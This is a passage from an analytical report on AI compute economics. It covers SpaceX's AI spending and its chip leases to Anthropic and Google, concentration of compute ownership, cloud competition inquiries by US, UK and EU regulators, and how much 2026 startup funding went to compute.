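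SpaceX's other businesses could not have paid for its AI spending. In 2025 Starlink had an operating profit of $4.4 billion, according to Tunguz, and the rocket business lost $0.7 billion. Without AI, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.7 billion instead of losing about $2.6 billion.

The gap is wider in cash. The Innovation Attorney puts the AI business's 2025 free cash flow at −$14 billion. It puts Starlink's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation at 63% of its $11.4 billion revenue, or about $7.2 billion. After $4.2 billion of capital spending, Starlink had about $3 billion left, enough to cover about a fifth of the AI business's shortfall. The rocket business probably used most of that $3 billion, since it lost money and had $3.8 billion of capital spending.

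SpaceX's AI capital spending exceeded its AI revenue by $8.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, before running costs. Starlink's operating profit of $2.4 billion would have covered about a quarter of the gap, so outside investors are paying for most of the expansion. SpaceX held $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September, up from $15.9 billion in March, according to its third-quarter report. According to Gerut, analysts expect its capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

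### The lease to Anthropic

Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, without giving a price. SpaceX published the terms in its prospectus two weeks later. Under the terms, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Law (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion over three years. The final prospectus in June put the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

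At Colossus 1's ratio of chips to power, 325,000 chips would need about 440 megawatts and cost roughly $12 billion at $27 million per megawatt. The full rent would repay that in nine or ten months, before electricity and other running costs. This is a very good return if Anthropic stays that long, but the original contract did not require it to.

Most press reports said either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, but they left out an initial period. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* describes an amendment SpaceX made in June: either side could give notice only after the first three months. Musk called the deal a 180-day lease, which is roughly the three months plus the notice period. He also said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the capacity back.

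According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it should publish the contracts. Companies have to file contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that the 90-day exit clause was inconsistent with such dependence and that it could easily give the capacity to other customers.

The two companies then enlarged the deal twice:

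| | Monthly rent at full capacity | Maximum total | Earliest notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | $1.25bn | about $45bn | after three months |
| September 2026 | not reported | $84.5bn | mostly 90 days' notice |
| October 2026 | about $3.1bn, expected from December | $120.5bn | January and March 2027, then 90 days |

The September figures come from 龙's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*, which cites Reuters. The October terms come from Anthropic's prospectus and supersede the $1.25 billion a month that many articles still give.

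Only about a fifth of the $120.5 billion is certain. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, its two agreements would end in early April and late May 2027. Even if it paid the full $3.1 billion every month from October 2026 through May 2027, the total would be less than $25 billion.

Anthropic was already SpaceX's largest customer by the third quarter. SpaceX reported that 34.5% of its revenue came from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). This was about $5.0 billion, more than SpaceX's operating profit of $2.8 billion. Without this rent, SpaceX would have made a loss, because it had already bought the chips and would have saved little except electricity.

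Anthropic's accounts also suggest that it is Customer B, since its $5.0 billion bill for short-term compute that quarter almost exactly matches what Customer B paid. Most of that money probably went to SpaceX, so part of SpaceX's new AI profit is a premium for having chips ready during a shortage.

### The rental to Google

Google signed a similar contract in June. It will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in all, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Verdict, a business news site, reports that the contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips and that the fee is lower until October. The full fee works out to about $8,400 a month per chip, more than twice the $3,800 in Anthropic's original contract. Newer chips would explain some of the difference, since Colossus 1 includes many older ones.

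*合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单* (董), also on Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the exit terms. If SpaceX missed the September 30 delivery date and a one-month grace period, Google could leave at once or take fewer chips for a lower fee. After December 31, 2026, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Google could be out by the end of March 2027, having paid about $5.5 billion at the full rate. Musk said in late November that Google wanted more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*), but he was speaking as the seller.

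Together, the two contracts should bring in about $4 billion a month from December, or $12 billion a quarter. Before running costs, that would cover almost three-quarters of AI capital spending at the third-quarter pace. If both customers left at the earliest date allowed, SpaceX would collect about $30 billion from October 2026 onwards instead of the headline $151 billion. SpaceX cannot cancel its commitments to buy the equipment, according to The Primer Desk, which analyses company filings. If the customers leave, SpaceX's shareholders would bear the losses first, followed by its bondholders.

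### Whether owning the chips was a mistake

xAI's history can support the view that frontier compute costs too much for a startup to own. The AI business spent four times its revenue on capital in 2025, and that revenue included X's advertising. The $20 billion January round would have paid for less than four months of capital spending at the pace SpaceX reached in the second quarter. Musk himself wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" lending to companies without substantial income outside AI data centres. He had an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with such companies, but xAI on its own would have been one of them.

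However, xAI was not obviously out of money when it merged. It had just closed its largest funding round, and Musk may have had other reasons to combine the two companies, such as his plans for computing in orbit. A smaller xAI that kept Colossus 1 and built more slowly might have reached May 2026 and signed the first Anthropic lease itself, but it could hardly have spent another $40 billion in nine months.

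The leases are good evidence that the chips are valuable. Anthropic's maximum payments nearly tripled in five months, and Google, the largest owner of AI computing power, still needed to rent more. Anthropic also has a reason to stay into 2027, since much of the longer-term capacity it has ordered will arrive after its first chance to leave SpaceX (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

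But xAI built the data centres to train and run Grok, and the prospectus describes the Anthropic deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". The Innovation Attorney reports that only 6.3 million of the AI business's 550 million monthly users are paying subscribers. With more paying customers, xAI might have had no spare capacity to rent out, so the problem may have been weak demand for Grok as much as the cost of ownership. A developer that rents its chips and finds too few customers still has to pay its cloud company, whereas xAI could rent its unused capacity to a competitor that needed it.

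Owning chips has therefore paid off during a shortage, for a company that could raise $111 billion in one month. Whether it pays off over the life of the chips depends on rents after the shortage eases. Craig Moffett, an analyst quoted in EconoTimes, argues that the build-out needs customers outside the technology industry, and SpaceX does not disclose how many such customers it has. Tesla, Musk's carmaker, may be SpaceX's next source of steady income, since SpaceX disclosed in October that it was evaluating a combination of the two companies.

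## What concentrated ownership of compute means for competition

Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. Three of them, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, rent chips to developers whose models compete with their own, which raises the worry that chip owners can decide who competes in AI. Evidence up to December 2026 partly supports this worry. Owners have shaped prices and contract terms, and small developers have sometimes failed to get chips at all, but OpenAI and Anthropic have found enough rival suppliers to keep growing.

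### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration in one of two ways. The concentration ratio adds up the shares of the largest firms, so for the five largest owners of AI compute it is 71%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares every firm's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Four firms with 25% each score 2,500, while one firm with 70% and three with 10% each score 5,200, even though four firms hold the whole market in both cases. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and US agencies usually call 1,000 to 1,800 moderately concentrated.

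The chip ownership index below uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The rough figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle add up to less than the five-company total implies, so the table scales all three up by the same proportion.

| Owner | Share of AI compute | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.9% | 620 |
| Microsoft | 17.3% | 298 |
| Meta | 11.6% | 133 |
| Amazon | 11.5% | 132 |
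| Oracle | 5.8% | 33 |
| CoreWeave | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 2.8% | 8 |
| All others | about 22% | under 100, if none is larger than CoreWeave |
| Total | 100% | about 1,240–1,340 |

The score indicates moderate concentration. Google's holdings account for half of it, and uncertainty about those holdings alone could move the total by about 200 points either way.

A competition authority judging a merger would first ask which products a buyer could substitute for one another, so it would not use this score. Chips that Meta uses to rank Instagram videos are no help to a startup looking for capacity. Counting only chips for rent leaves out Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies and the half of Google's capacity that does not go to its cloud business. The index is then about 1,400 if all the small owners rent out their chips and about 2,400 if none do, so whether it exceeds the 1,800 line depends on companies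 about which little is known.

Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, reports worldwide cloud market shares of 28% for Amazon's AWS, 21% for Microsoft's Azure and 14% for Google. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) gives market shares as ranges for the UK and the European Economic Area.

| What the index measures | Largest shares | HHI |
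|---|---|---|
| AI compute produced, by chip designer | Nvidia 65%, Google 19% | about 4,600 |
| Basic cloud infrastructure, UK and EEA, 2024 | Microsoft and AWS 30–40% each, Google 5–10% | 1,825–3,400 |
| Cloud services, worldwide | AWS 28%, Azure 21%, Google 14% | 1,420–1,890 |
| AI compute owned | Google 25%, Microsoft 17%, Meta and Amazon 12% each | 1,240–1,340 |

Google owns the most AI chips but comes third in cloud services, because most cloud customers rent storage, databases and ordinary processors. Chip supply is the most concentrated of these markets, so even a developer that buys its own hardware to avoid the cloud companies will probably pay Nvidia.

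Chip ownership is an even weaker guide to the market for AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no compute, yet together they had about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX's AI business owned its chips but needed so few of them that it rented a large share to Anthropic.

### From owning chips to controlling AI

The argument for concern has four premises:

1. Frontier models need compute on a scale that few companies can buy.
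2. Few companies own that compute.
3. Other developers must therefore rent from those companies.
4. The owners can exploit this through exclusive contracts, minimum spending, inside information about their tenants, or better treatment for their own models.

If all four are true, a handful of companies can choose their own competitors.

### How much compute a frontier model needs

In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the cost would rise towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The FTC staff cited his remarks as evidence that developers need enormous computing power.

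Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent progress and says outsiders have typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute.

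An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Assuming it averages 40% of that speed, because chips lose time waiting for data, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have finished it in two and a half days. At about $5.30 per chip-hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX, the run would cost roughly $370 million, which dozens of companies could afford.

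Smaller developers have produced strong models. Many release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This saves them a large expense, because cloud companies and users supply the chips that run the models.

- Mistral, a French developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that it had released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Size alone doesn't show that the model is good.
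- Chinese companies had officially bought less computing power by the end of 2025 than Anthropic alone was using, though smuggling may have doubled their supply. Josh You of Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's were "not too far behind in quality".
- Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, beat Amazon's new open-weight model Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI in December 2026. Amazon owns at least 2 million H100e. It did design Ergo to be cheap, so the comparison doesn't show the best that Amazon could do.

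However, the final training run is only a small part of a leading developer's spending. The $370 million run would be less than 4% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. Most of the rest pays for experiments, training runs that never become products, and serving customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and one cloud company told the FTC that the quality of results depended mostly on the computing power available for training.

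A company with a few hundred million dollars can train a very good model, but it probably can't run the research programme that produces the best one, or serve tens of millions of users by itself. Whether that matters for competition depends on how much customers will pay for a model that is a few months ahead. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which suggests that many business customers pay a great deal for one.

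### How hard it is to become an owner

Ownership of compute is concentrated, but newcomers have still been able to enter. CoreWeave and SpaceX now rent out large amounts of compute, and Google's sales of TPUs to outside customers spread ownership more widely. Anthropic is one of the buyers and has begun to arrange its own data centres.

All of these newcomers needed very large sums. SpaceX raised $111 billion in June 2026 alone. The CMA found substantial barriers to entry in basic cloud infrastructure, because companies have to pay upfront for data centres and servers that are hard to resell, and because larger providers have lower average costs. It also found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. New competitors would normally have reduced those returns if the market had been easy to enter.

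### Who depends on whom

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, but each rents from several companies. OpenAI's largest contracts are with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Each of Anthropic's five largest published commitments makes up at most about a quarter of their total, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon together account for about half of that total.

Compute suppliers also depend on the AI companies that buy from them. OpenAI accounts for nearly half of Oracle's backlog, and Anthropic for about a third of SpaceX's revenue. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google equals about a fifth of Google's backlog. Oracle could hardly cut off OpenAI without wrecking its own plans, and Google would lose a very large customer if it drove Anthropic away.

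How much this protects the developers depends on how scarce chips are. In 2026, an owner that lost a tenant could quickly find another. In a slump, the tenant would have more bargaining power, unless it had promised to pay for capacity it no longer needed.

Small developers can't bargain like this. FTC staff quote a 2023 internal document in which a cloud company said it could not serve a growing number of startups, which needed short bursts of AI chips and couldn't commit to long contracts. In another, a cloud company complained that a few large customers on steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and described "hoarding behavior". Developers told reporters in late 2023 that they were waiting months for servers. These documents are old, but You thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the 30% rise in rental prices in 2026. Orders from their largest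 competitors may therefore have been a bigger threat to small developers that year than the companies that own the chips.

### What owners can do to their tenants

Exclusive contracts have been the clearest restriction on competition, and the largest one has ended. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023. Microsoft later kept only the first right to supply OpenAI's compute, which it gave up in October 2025. The arrangement seems to have ended because OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft would supply, without any regulator intervening.

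Other restrictions are harder for outsiders to see. In at least one of the three partnerships that the FTC staff studied, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before its partner's cloud had it, or offer a better version on its own service to win customers.

Minimum spending commitments leave a developer free to use other clouds as long as it keeps growing. The CMA found that such agreements, which are common in the industry, do not harm competition in their current form because rival providers can profitably compete against them. But most cloud customers are much smaller than an AI developer and don't have a cloud company as a shareholder.

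The effect could be stronger in a slump. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year, and its compute bill in the third quarter ran at an annual rate of about $40 billion. If its needs fell by a third, to about $26 billion, the minimum payments would exceed the cost of all the compute it needed. Anthropic would cancel the contracts it could, starting with SpaceX, and smaller suppliers would lose its business even if they were cheaper.

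According to FTC staff, cloud companies that financed AI developers also gained access to some of the developers' model specifications, development methods, finances and customer usage figures. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" that would help it become a significant model developer. Staff did not report that any company had used the information to copy a partner's product.

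Executives at one cloud company agreed that spending twice on generative AI made little sense, given what the company had already invested in its partner. The partnership may have removed a competitor by persuading the company not to develop its own models, though it could afford to. The effect does not seem to have lasted, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all now develop their own models.

The most serious possibility is that an owner refuses to rent to a rival or gives its own models the best chips. Suppose a cloud company keeps 35 cents of profit from each dollar of rent (an invented figure). Turning down a contract worth $10 billion a year would cost it $3.5 billion a year if the chips stood idle, but almost nothing if another customer were waiting. Refusing therefore costs the owner least during a shortage, when the rejected developer would also find it hardest to rent elsewhere.

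During the 2026 shortage of computing capacity, Google rented more capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its Gemini models. It had reasons besides the rent, since it owns part of Anthropic and wants customers for its TPUs. FTC staff pointed out that such a stake could also make the owner less willing to supply developers that compete with the company it has invested in. A cloud company could therefore treat OpenAI or Anthropic well and still harm competition by restricting supply to their rivals.

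### What economists expect

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe fierce competition among the leading developers but think the market could become more concentrated. Training a model is a large fixed cost that a developer can spread over any number of users, so the largest developer has the lowest cost per user. Their two main concerns are that the market could tip towards a single leader, and that companies operating at several levels, such as chips, cloud and models, could use their strength at one level to win at another.

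*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) predicts that a few large companies will dominate AI and newcomers will end up in subordinate roles, as in earlier technological upheavals. Knowledge about AI models spreads quickly, which should help newcomers, but they also need computing infrastructure, and established firms can restrict access to it. The paper suggests shared access to such specialised assets as a remedy. It also argues that open models may depend on one "rogue" technology giant that supports openness to hurt its rivals.

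Anthropic has since become a $1.5 trillion company whose suppliers have little say in how it is run, which counts against the prediction about newcomers. However, much of what its customers pay still goes to the owners of chips. Chinese developers, none of them close to Google's size, have done much to keep open-weight models competitive.

Newer evidence also weighs against tipping. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software makers access to many developers' models. New models won users within weeks, and applications commonly used several models at once. OpenRouter's users probably care more than most about switching easily, so the result may not hold for a company that has built its products around one supplier.

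Concentration could also move from the companies that own chips to those that use them. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers each used between 4% and 11% of running AI compute, and their squared shares added up to about 325. If the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by half each year, it would reach 62% by the end of 2028. Split evenly, the two companies' squared shares alone would add up to more than 1,900.

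### The US study of cloud partnerships

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone. Its January 2025 staff report named three areas to watch: access to compute and skilled engineers, the cost of switching cloud providers, and cloud companies' access to sensitive information. The report made no finding on whether the partnerships harmed competition or broke the law, which would have required evidence from other companies in the market.

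Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted to publish the report but objected to that discussion. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, he called it speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". His main reason was that staff had looked at only three partnerships and finished within a year. But he also wrote that the FTC must prevent large technology companies from controlling AI innovators to blunt competition from them. He became the agency's chairman a few days later.

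In August 2025, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* that the report's significance under the new administration was uncertain. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over any of the three partnerships since then. The partnerships have changed a great deal, and Amazon now owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The British cloud inquiry

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. One reason is that cloud companies charge egress fees for moving data out. Another is that each provider builds its services differently, so customers who switch have to rewrite software and retrain staff. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above a competitive level, UK customers would be overpaying by about £500 million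 a year.

The CMA treated AI as a side issue. It found that renting AI chips had little effect on the rest of the cloud market, because customers can't use AI chips in place of ordinary cloud services and only a small number of companies, mostly AI developers, rented them. It expected AI to matter more over time. *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK*, an article from the GW Competition & Innovation Lab, criticises the CMA for leaving AI chips out of its analysis and so missing a shift in the market. That criticism has become stronger since 2025, because Amazon now tells investors that customers who spend more on AI also use more of its older services.

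The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS strategic market status, which would let it write rules for each company's conduct. On March 31, 2026, the CMA's board declined to open investigations into whether to grant that status, a decision that Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* describes as a surprise. Instead, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to lower egress fees and make their services work better with other clouds, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software*.

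In October 2026 the CMA thought that further action could improve choice in cloud services, according to its page *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November it asked for evidence about two technical sources of lock-in: the systems that control who can log in to what, and Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines.

The CMA has gone further with Microsoft's business software, proposing in October to give the company strategic market status there. In *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, Woollacott (2026) reports that the CMA plans to examine whether other AI providers can compete on equal terms with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* gives February 2027 as the date for a decision. The concern is distribution, because a company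 that already sells a business its document, email and spreadsheet software can put its own assistant in front of every employee, however many chips its rivals have rented.

### The European Commission's designations

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for "gatekeepers", large companies that businesses depend on to reach their customers. A company normally qualifies by meeting size thresholds, including at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies had avoided this test because they sell mainly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure that did not depend on the thresholds, and on December 8, 2026 it designated both as gatekeepers.

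The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* explains that the Commission designated AWS and Azure because they are the EU's two largest cloud providers, have led the market for nearly two decades, and have proprietary technical features that make it difficult for businesses to leave. The Commission adds that the companies' large investments in AI services reinforce these advantages. It therefore gives AI more weight than the CMA did in 2025, although both authorities identify customers' difficulty in switching as the underlying problem.

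Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, and a gatekeeper that breaks the rules faces fines of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Kirkwood points to two obligations that fit cloud services. Gatekeepers must let users move their data continuously and in real time, and must not restrict switching between software that users reach through the platform. Few of the law's other obligations suit cloud computing, and none entitles an AI developer to rent chips from a competitor. The designations should therefore help a hospital or bank that wants to change provider much more than they help a startup that wants to train a model.

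Google Cloud is not on the list, although Google owns more AI compute than either designated company. *Levelling the playing field for cloud services*, by the campaign group Open Markets Institute, calls on the Commission to investigate Google Cloud because Google can link it to its strength in other markets, including AI and search.

The Commission's third investigation, into whether the law's obligations suit cloud services, was still open in December 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act*, it covers how well different clouds work together, business users' access to data, the bundling of products and unbalanced contract terms. It is closer to the terms in AI developers' contracts, and the Commission may update the obligations as a result.

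## How much of a headline funding round pays for compute

A startup that competes with the owners of chips usually has to raise money to rent them, but not all of a large funding round goes to compute. Startups announced roughly $700 billion of rounds in the first nine months of 2026. Perhaps $25–110 billion of that came from investors other than hyperscalers and chip makers and had been spent on compute by the end of September. That is 5–21% of the $515 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent on capital investment over the same months.

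### The 2026 total, step by step

The low column starts from Crunchbase's total for venture funding, and the high column starts from PitchBook's. Each row shows what is left after one more deduction.

| What remains, January–September 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| All venture funding | $669bn | $731bn |
| AI startups only | $488bn | $534bn |
| Paid by the end of September | $423bn | $524bn |
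| Without money from hyperscalers and chip makers | $299bn | $416bn |
| Already spent | $69bn | $194bn |
| Spent on compute | $25bn | $110bn |
| Not already in the four companies' capital spending | $15bn | $60bn |

Removing rounds outside AI is the easiest step. AI startups raised $242 billion in the first quarter, according to Crunchbase data cited by Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency. They raised more than 70% of the $205 billion total in the second quarter, or at least $144 billion, and $102 billion in the third, which makes $488 billion. PitchBook's data put AI at 82.7% of US funding, or $427 billion. Startups in the rest of the world raised about $215 billion. If half of that went to AI, the same share as worldwide in 2025, the global AI total is $534 billion.

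A few large rounds can greatly change AI's share of US venture funding. The share was 86% in the first half of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026). The nine-month figures imply that it fell to about 69% in the third quarter.

The next deduction is money that investors had promised but not paid. The high column removes only SoftBank's last $10 billion for OpenAI, which was due on October 1, just too late to count. The low column also removes Nvidia's $30 billion for OpenAI, because Nvidia has not disclosed its payments, and about $25 billion for startups other than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The $25 billion is a guess that a tenth of the money those startups announced had not been paid.

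Suppliers' money comes out because it starts in the accounts of companies that already own or make the chips. Amazon paid $50 billion to OpenAI and $5 billion to Anthropic. Google paid Anthropic about $10 billion, and Alphabet reportedly put about $13 billion into Waymo, its self-driving-car company. That makes $78 billion. The two columns then differ:

- The high column adds Nvidia's $30 billion for OpenAI, which it treats as paid, for a total of $108 billion.
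- The low column has already removed that $30 billion as unpaid. It therefore assumes that the $31 billion Nvidia put into private companies in the six months to July went to other startups. It also removes $5 billion from Microsoft for Anthropic and about $10 billion of other private stakes that Alphabet bought, for a total of $124 billion.

Therefore, neither column includes Nvidia's promise to OpenAI, whether or not Nvidia has paid it. Even $124 billion may be too low, because the calculation includes nothing for Samsung, a memory chip maker that Fortune (2026) lists among the strategic partners in Anthropic's May round.

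### Money in the bank and money spent on other things

Unspent cash is the largest deduction after that, at $222–230 billion. It includes nearly all of the $95 billion that Anthropic raised in its two rounds, since its revenue almost covered its costs. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) found that by the end of June Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. PitchBook's (2026) preview of the share listing said Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital. Anthropic still held more than that at the end of June, so the preview mistook money raised for money spent.

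OpenAI's spending is harder to estimate. If it lost about $11 billion in each of the first three quarters, as it did in the third, it used up roughly $33 billion. SoftBank and the smaller investors had paid it about $32 billion by the end of that period. The high column assumes OpenAI spent their money first, leaving none. The low column assumes it drew evenly on everything it had received, including Amazon's $50 billion, which leaves $19 billion of the $32 billion unspent. xAI must have spent the $20 billion it raised in January, since SpaceX put $40 billion into AI data centres and equipment in nine months.

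For the remaining startups, the share already spent has to be estimated. A company that raised money between January and September had held it for four and a half months on average. If the round was meant to last two years, the company had used about a fifth of it, which is the low estimate. The high estimate is half, to allow for startups that buy equipment at once and for those still spending money from 2025.

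The last deduction before correcting for double counting is spending on things other than compute, mainly salaries and marketing. Good evidence exists only for the largest developers. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates from OpenAI's leaked accounts that close to half went to Microsoft. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 equals about 60% of its third-quarter costs. In the first quarter, capital spending was about three-quarters of xAI's combined capital spending and operating loss.

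| | Outside money spent, low | Share on compute, low | Outside money spent, high | Share on compute, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13bn | 48% | $32bn | 60% |
| xAI | $20bn | 75% | $20bn | 100% |
| Other AI startups | $36bn | 10% | $142bn | 50% |
| Spent on compute | $25bn | | $110bn | |

The share that other startups spend on compute is the least certain number in the calculation. Changing it from 50% to 10% would cut the high estimate from $110 billion to $53 billion. These startups vary widely. Databricks, which sells data software, and Safe Superintelligence, a research laboratory, each raised $5 billion in the third quarter, according to International Business Times, and there is no reason to think they divide their spending the same way. Data-centre startups raised over $10 billion that quarter and presumably spend nearly all their money on computing capacity, while a company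 that issues payment cards may spend very little.

None of this means that startups use little compute, since Anthropic paid for most of its own out of revenue.

### Rent that pays for chips already counted

The comparison should exclude rent paid to the four companies, because their capital spending already includes the chips. xAI's chips are an addition, because it bought them itself and SpaceX is not one of the four. Rent paid to Oracle or CoreWeave also pays for chips outside the four companies' total. Oracle accounts for about 44% of OpenAI's three big cloud contracts. If all AI startups sent that share of their rent to companies outside the four, the high estimate would be $60 billion, made up of 44% of $90 billion in rent, or $40 billion, plus xAI's $20 billion. If they rented only from the four, the low estimate would be xAI's $15 billion alone.

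The corrected sum is therefore the four companies' $515 billion plus $15–60 billion, or $530–575 billion. Adding the two headline totals would give $1.2 trillion.

### Alphabet's money in Waymo's round

Waymo's $16 billion round shows how a large company's money gets into the venture totals. In *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), Waymo named the investment firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia Capital as leaders of the round and Alphabet as its majority investor, but did not say how much each investor had put in.

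Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reported that Alphabet would provide about $13 billion, or 81%, of Waymo's $16 billion round. Waymo confirmed only that its parent was taking part, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). But Alphabet's accounts support the report, since they show that it received $3.8 billion from selling stakes in its subsidiaries in the first half of 2026. If Waymo's outside investors paid during those months, Alphabet must have provided at least $12.2 billion, or 76%. Some of the $3.8 billion probably came from Isomorphic Labs' round instead, which would bring Alphabet's share closer to 81%.

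Waymo's $16 billion round valued it at $126 billion, including the new money. Outsiders paid about $3 billion for roughly 2.4% of the company, while Alphabet moved $13 billion from one part of its business to another. Venture totals include the full $16 billion. Waymo plans to use the money to bring its robotaxis to more cities, so much of it will pay for things other than data centres. If Waymo uses Google's computers, Alphabet's capital spending already includes their cost.

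### Large companies' share since 2023

PitchBook estimated that generative AI startups raised about $27 billion in 2023. Microsoft, Google and Amazon supplied two-thirds of it, or $18 billion, according to Hammond's *Generative AI boom largely funded by a handful of tech companies* (2023). Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was more than half of that $18 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants invested more in generative AI startups than VCs this year* (2023) cites a report that a "significant" part of the $10 billion would come as credit for Microsoft's cloud. Such credit pays for compute directly, but the startup can't spend it anywhere else.

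The closest comparison for 2026 is the $217 billion in funding rounds that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the first half of the year. Amazon and Google had paid about $65 billion of it by the end of July. That is 30%, or 32% with the $5 billion Microsoft promised Anthropic. Microsoft also put an undisclosed sum of at most $12 billion into OpenAI's round, so the three companies' share was at most 38%. The share across all generative AI startups is probably lower, since the largest suppliers concentrate their investments in the two largest developers.

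The three companies' share has therefore fallen by roughly half since 2023, although they now pay over three times as much. Nvidia has made up part of the drop, and its $30 billion for OpenAI raises the suppliers' share to 44%. That share reaches 51% if all of the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic in 2025 went into the February round.

### Questions to ask of a funding announcement

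The same deductions work for a single round, even when the answers are incomplete.

1. How much has the company received? "Commitments" and "up to" are signs that some of the money will come later. The investors' own filings are often more precise than the startup's announcement, as Amazon's and SoftBank's were for OpenAI.
2. Who paid, and how much each? The firms that lead a round may not be the largest investors. Waymo's three lead investors, together with all the other outsiders, supplied about a fifth of the money.
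3. What conditions apply to the rest? Revenue targets, like Google's for Anthropic, are riskier for a startup than capacity milestones, like Amazon's.
4. What did the startup promise in return? Anthropic announced its $65 billion round alongside agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom. In September, Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, reported $518 billion of compute that Anthropic largely could not cancel, more than five times what it had raised in funding rounds that year.
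5. What revenue and debt does the company have? A startup with revenue close to its costs can keep a round in reserve, while one without revenue has to live on it. Debt can use up the money too. CoreWeave's bonds yield 15%, although its business needs rates closer to 6%, according to a calculation cited by Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*. On $10 billion of debt, the difference is $900 million a year.

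### A smaller round: Mirendil

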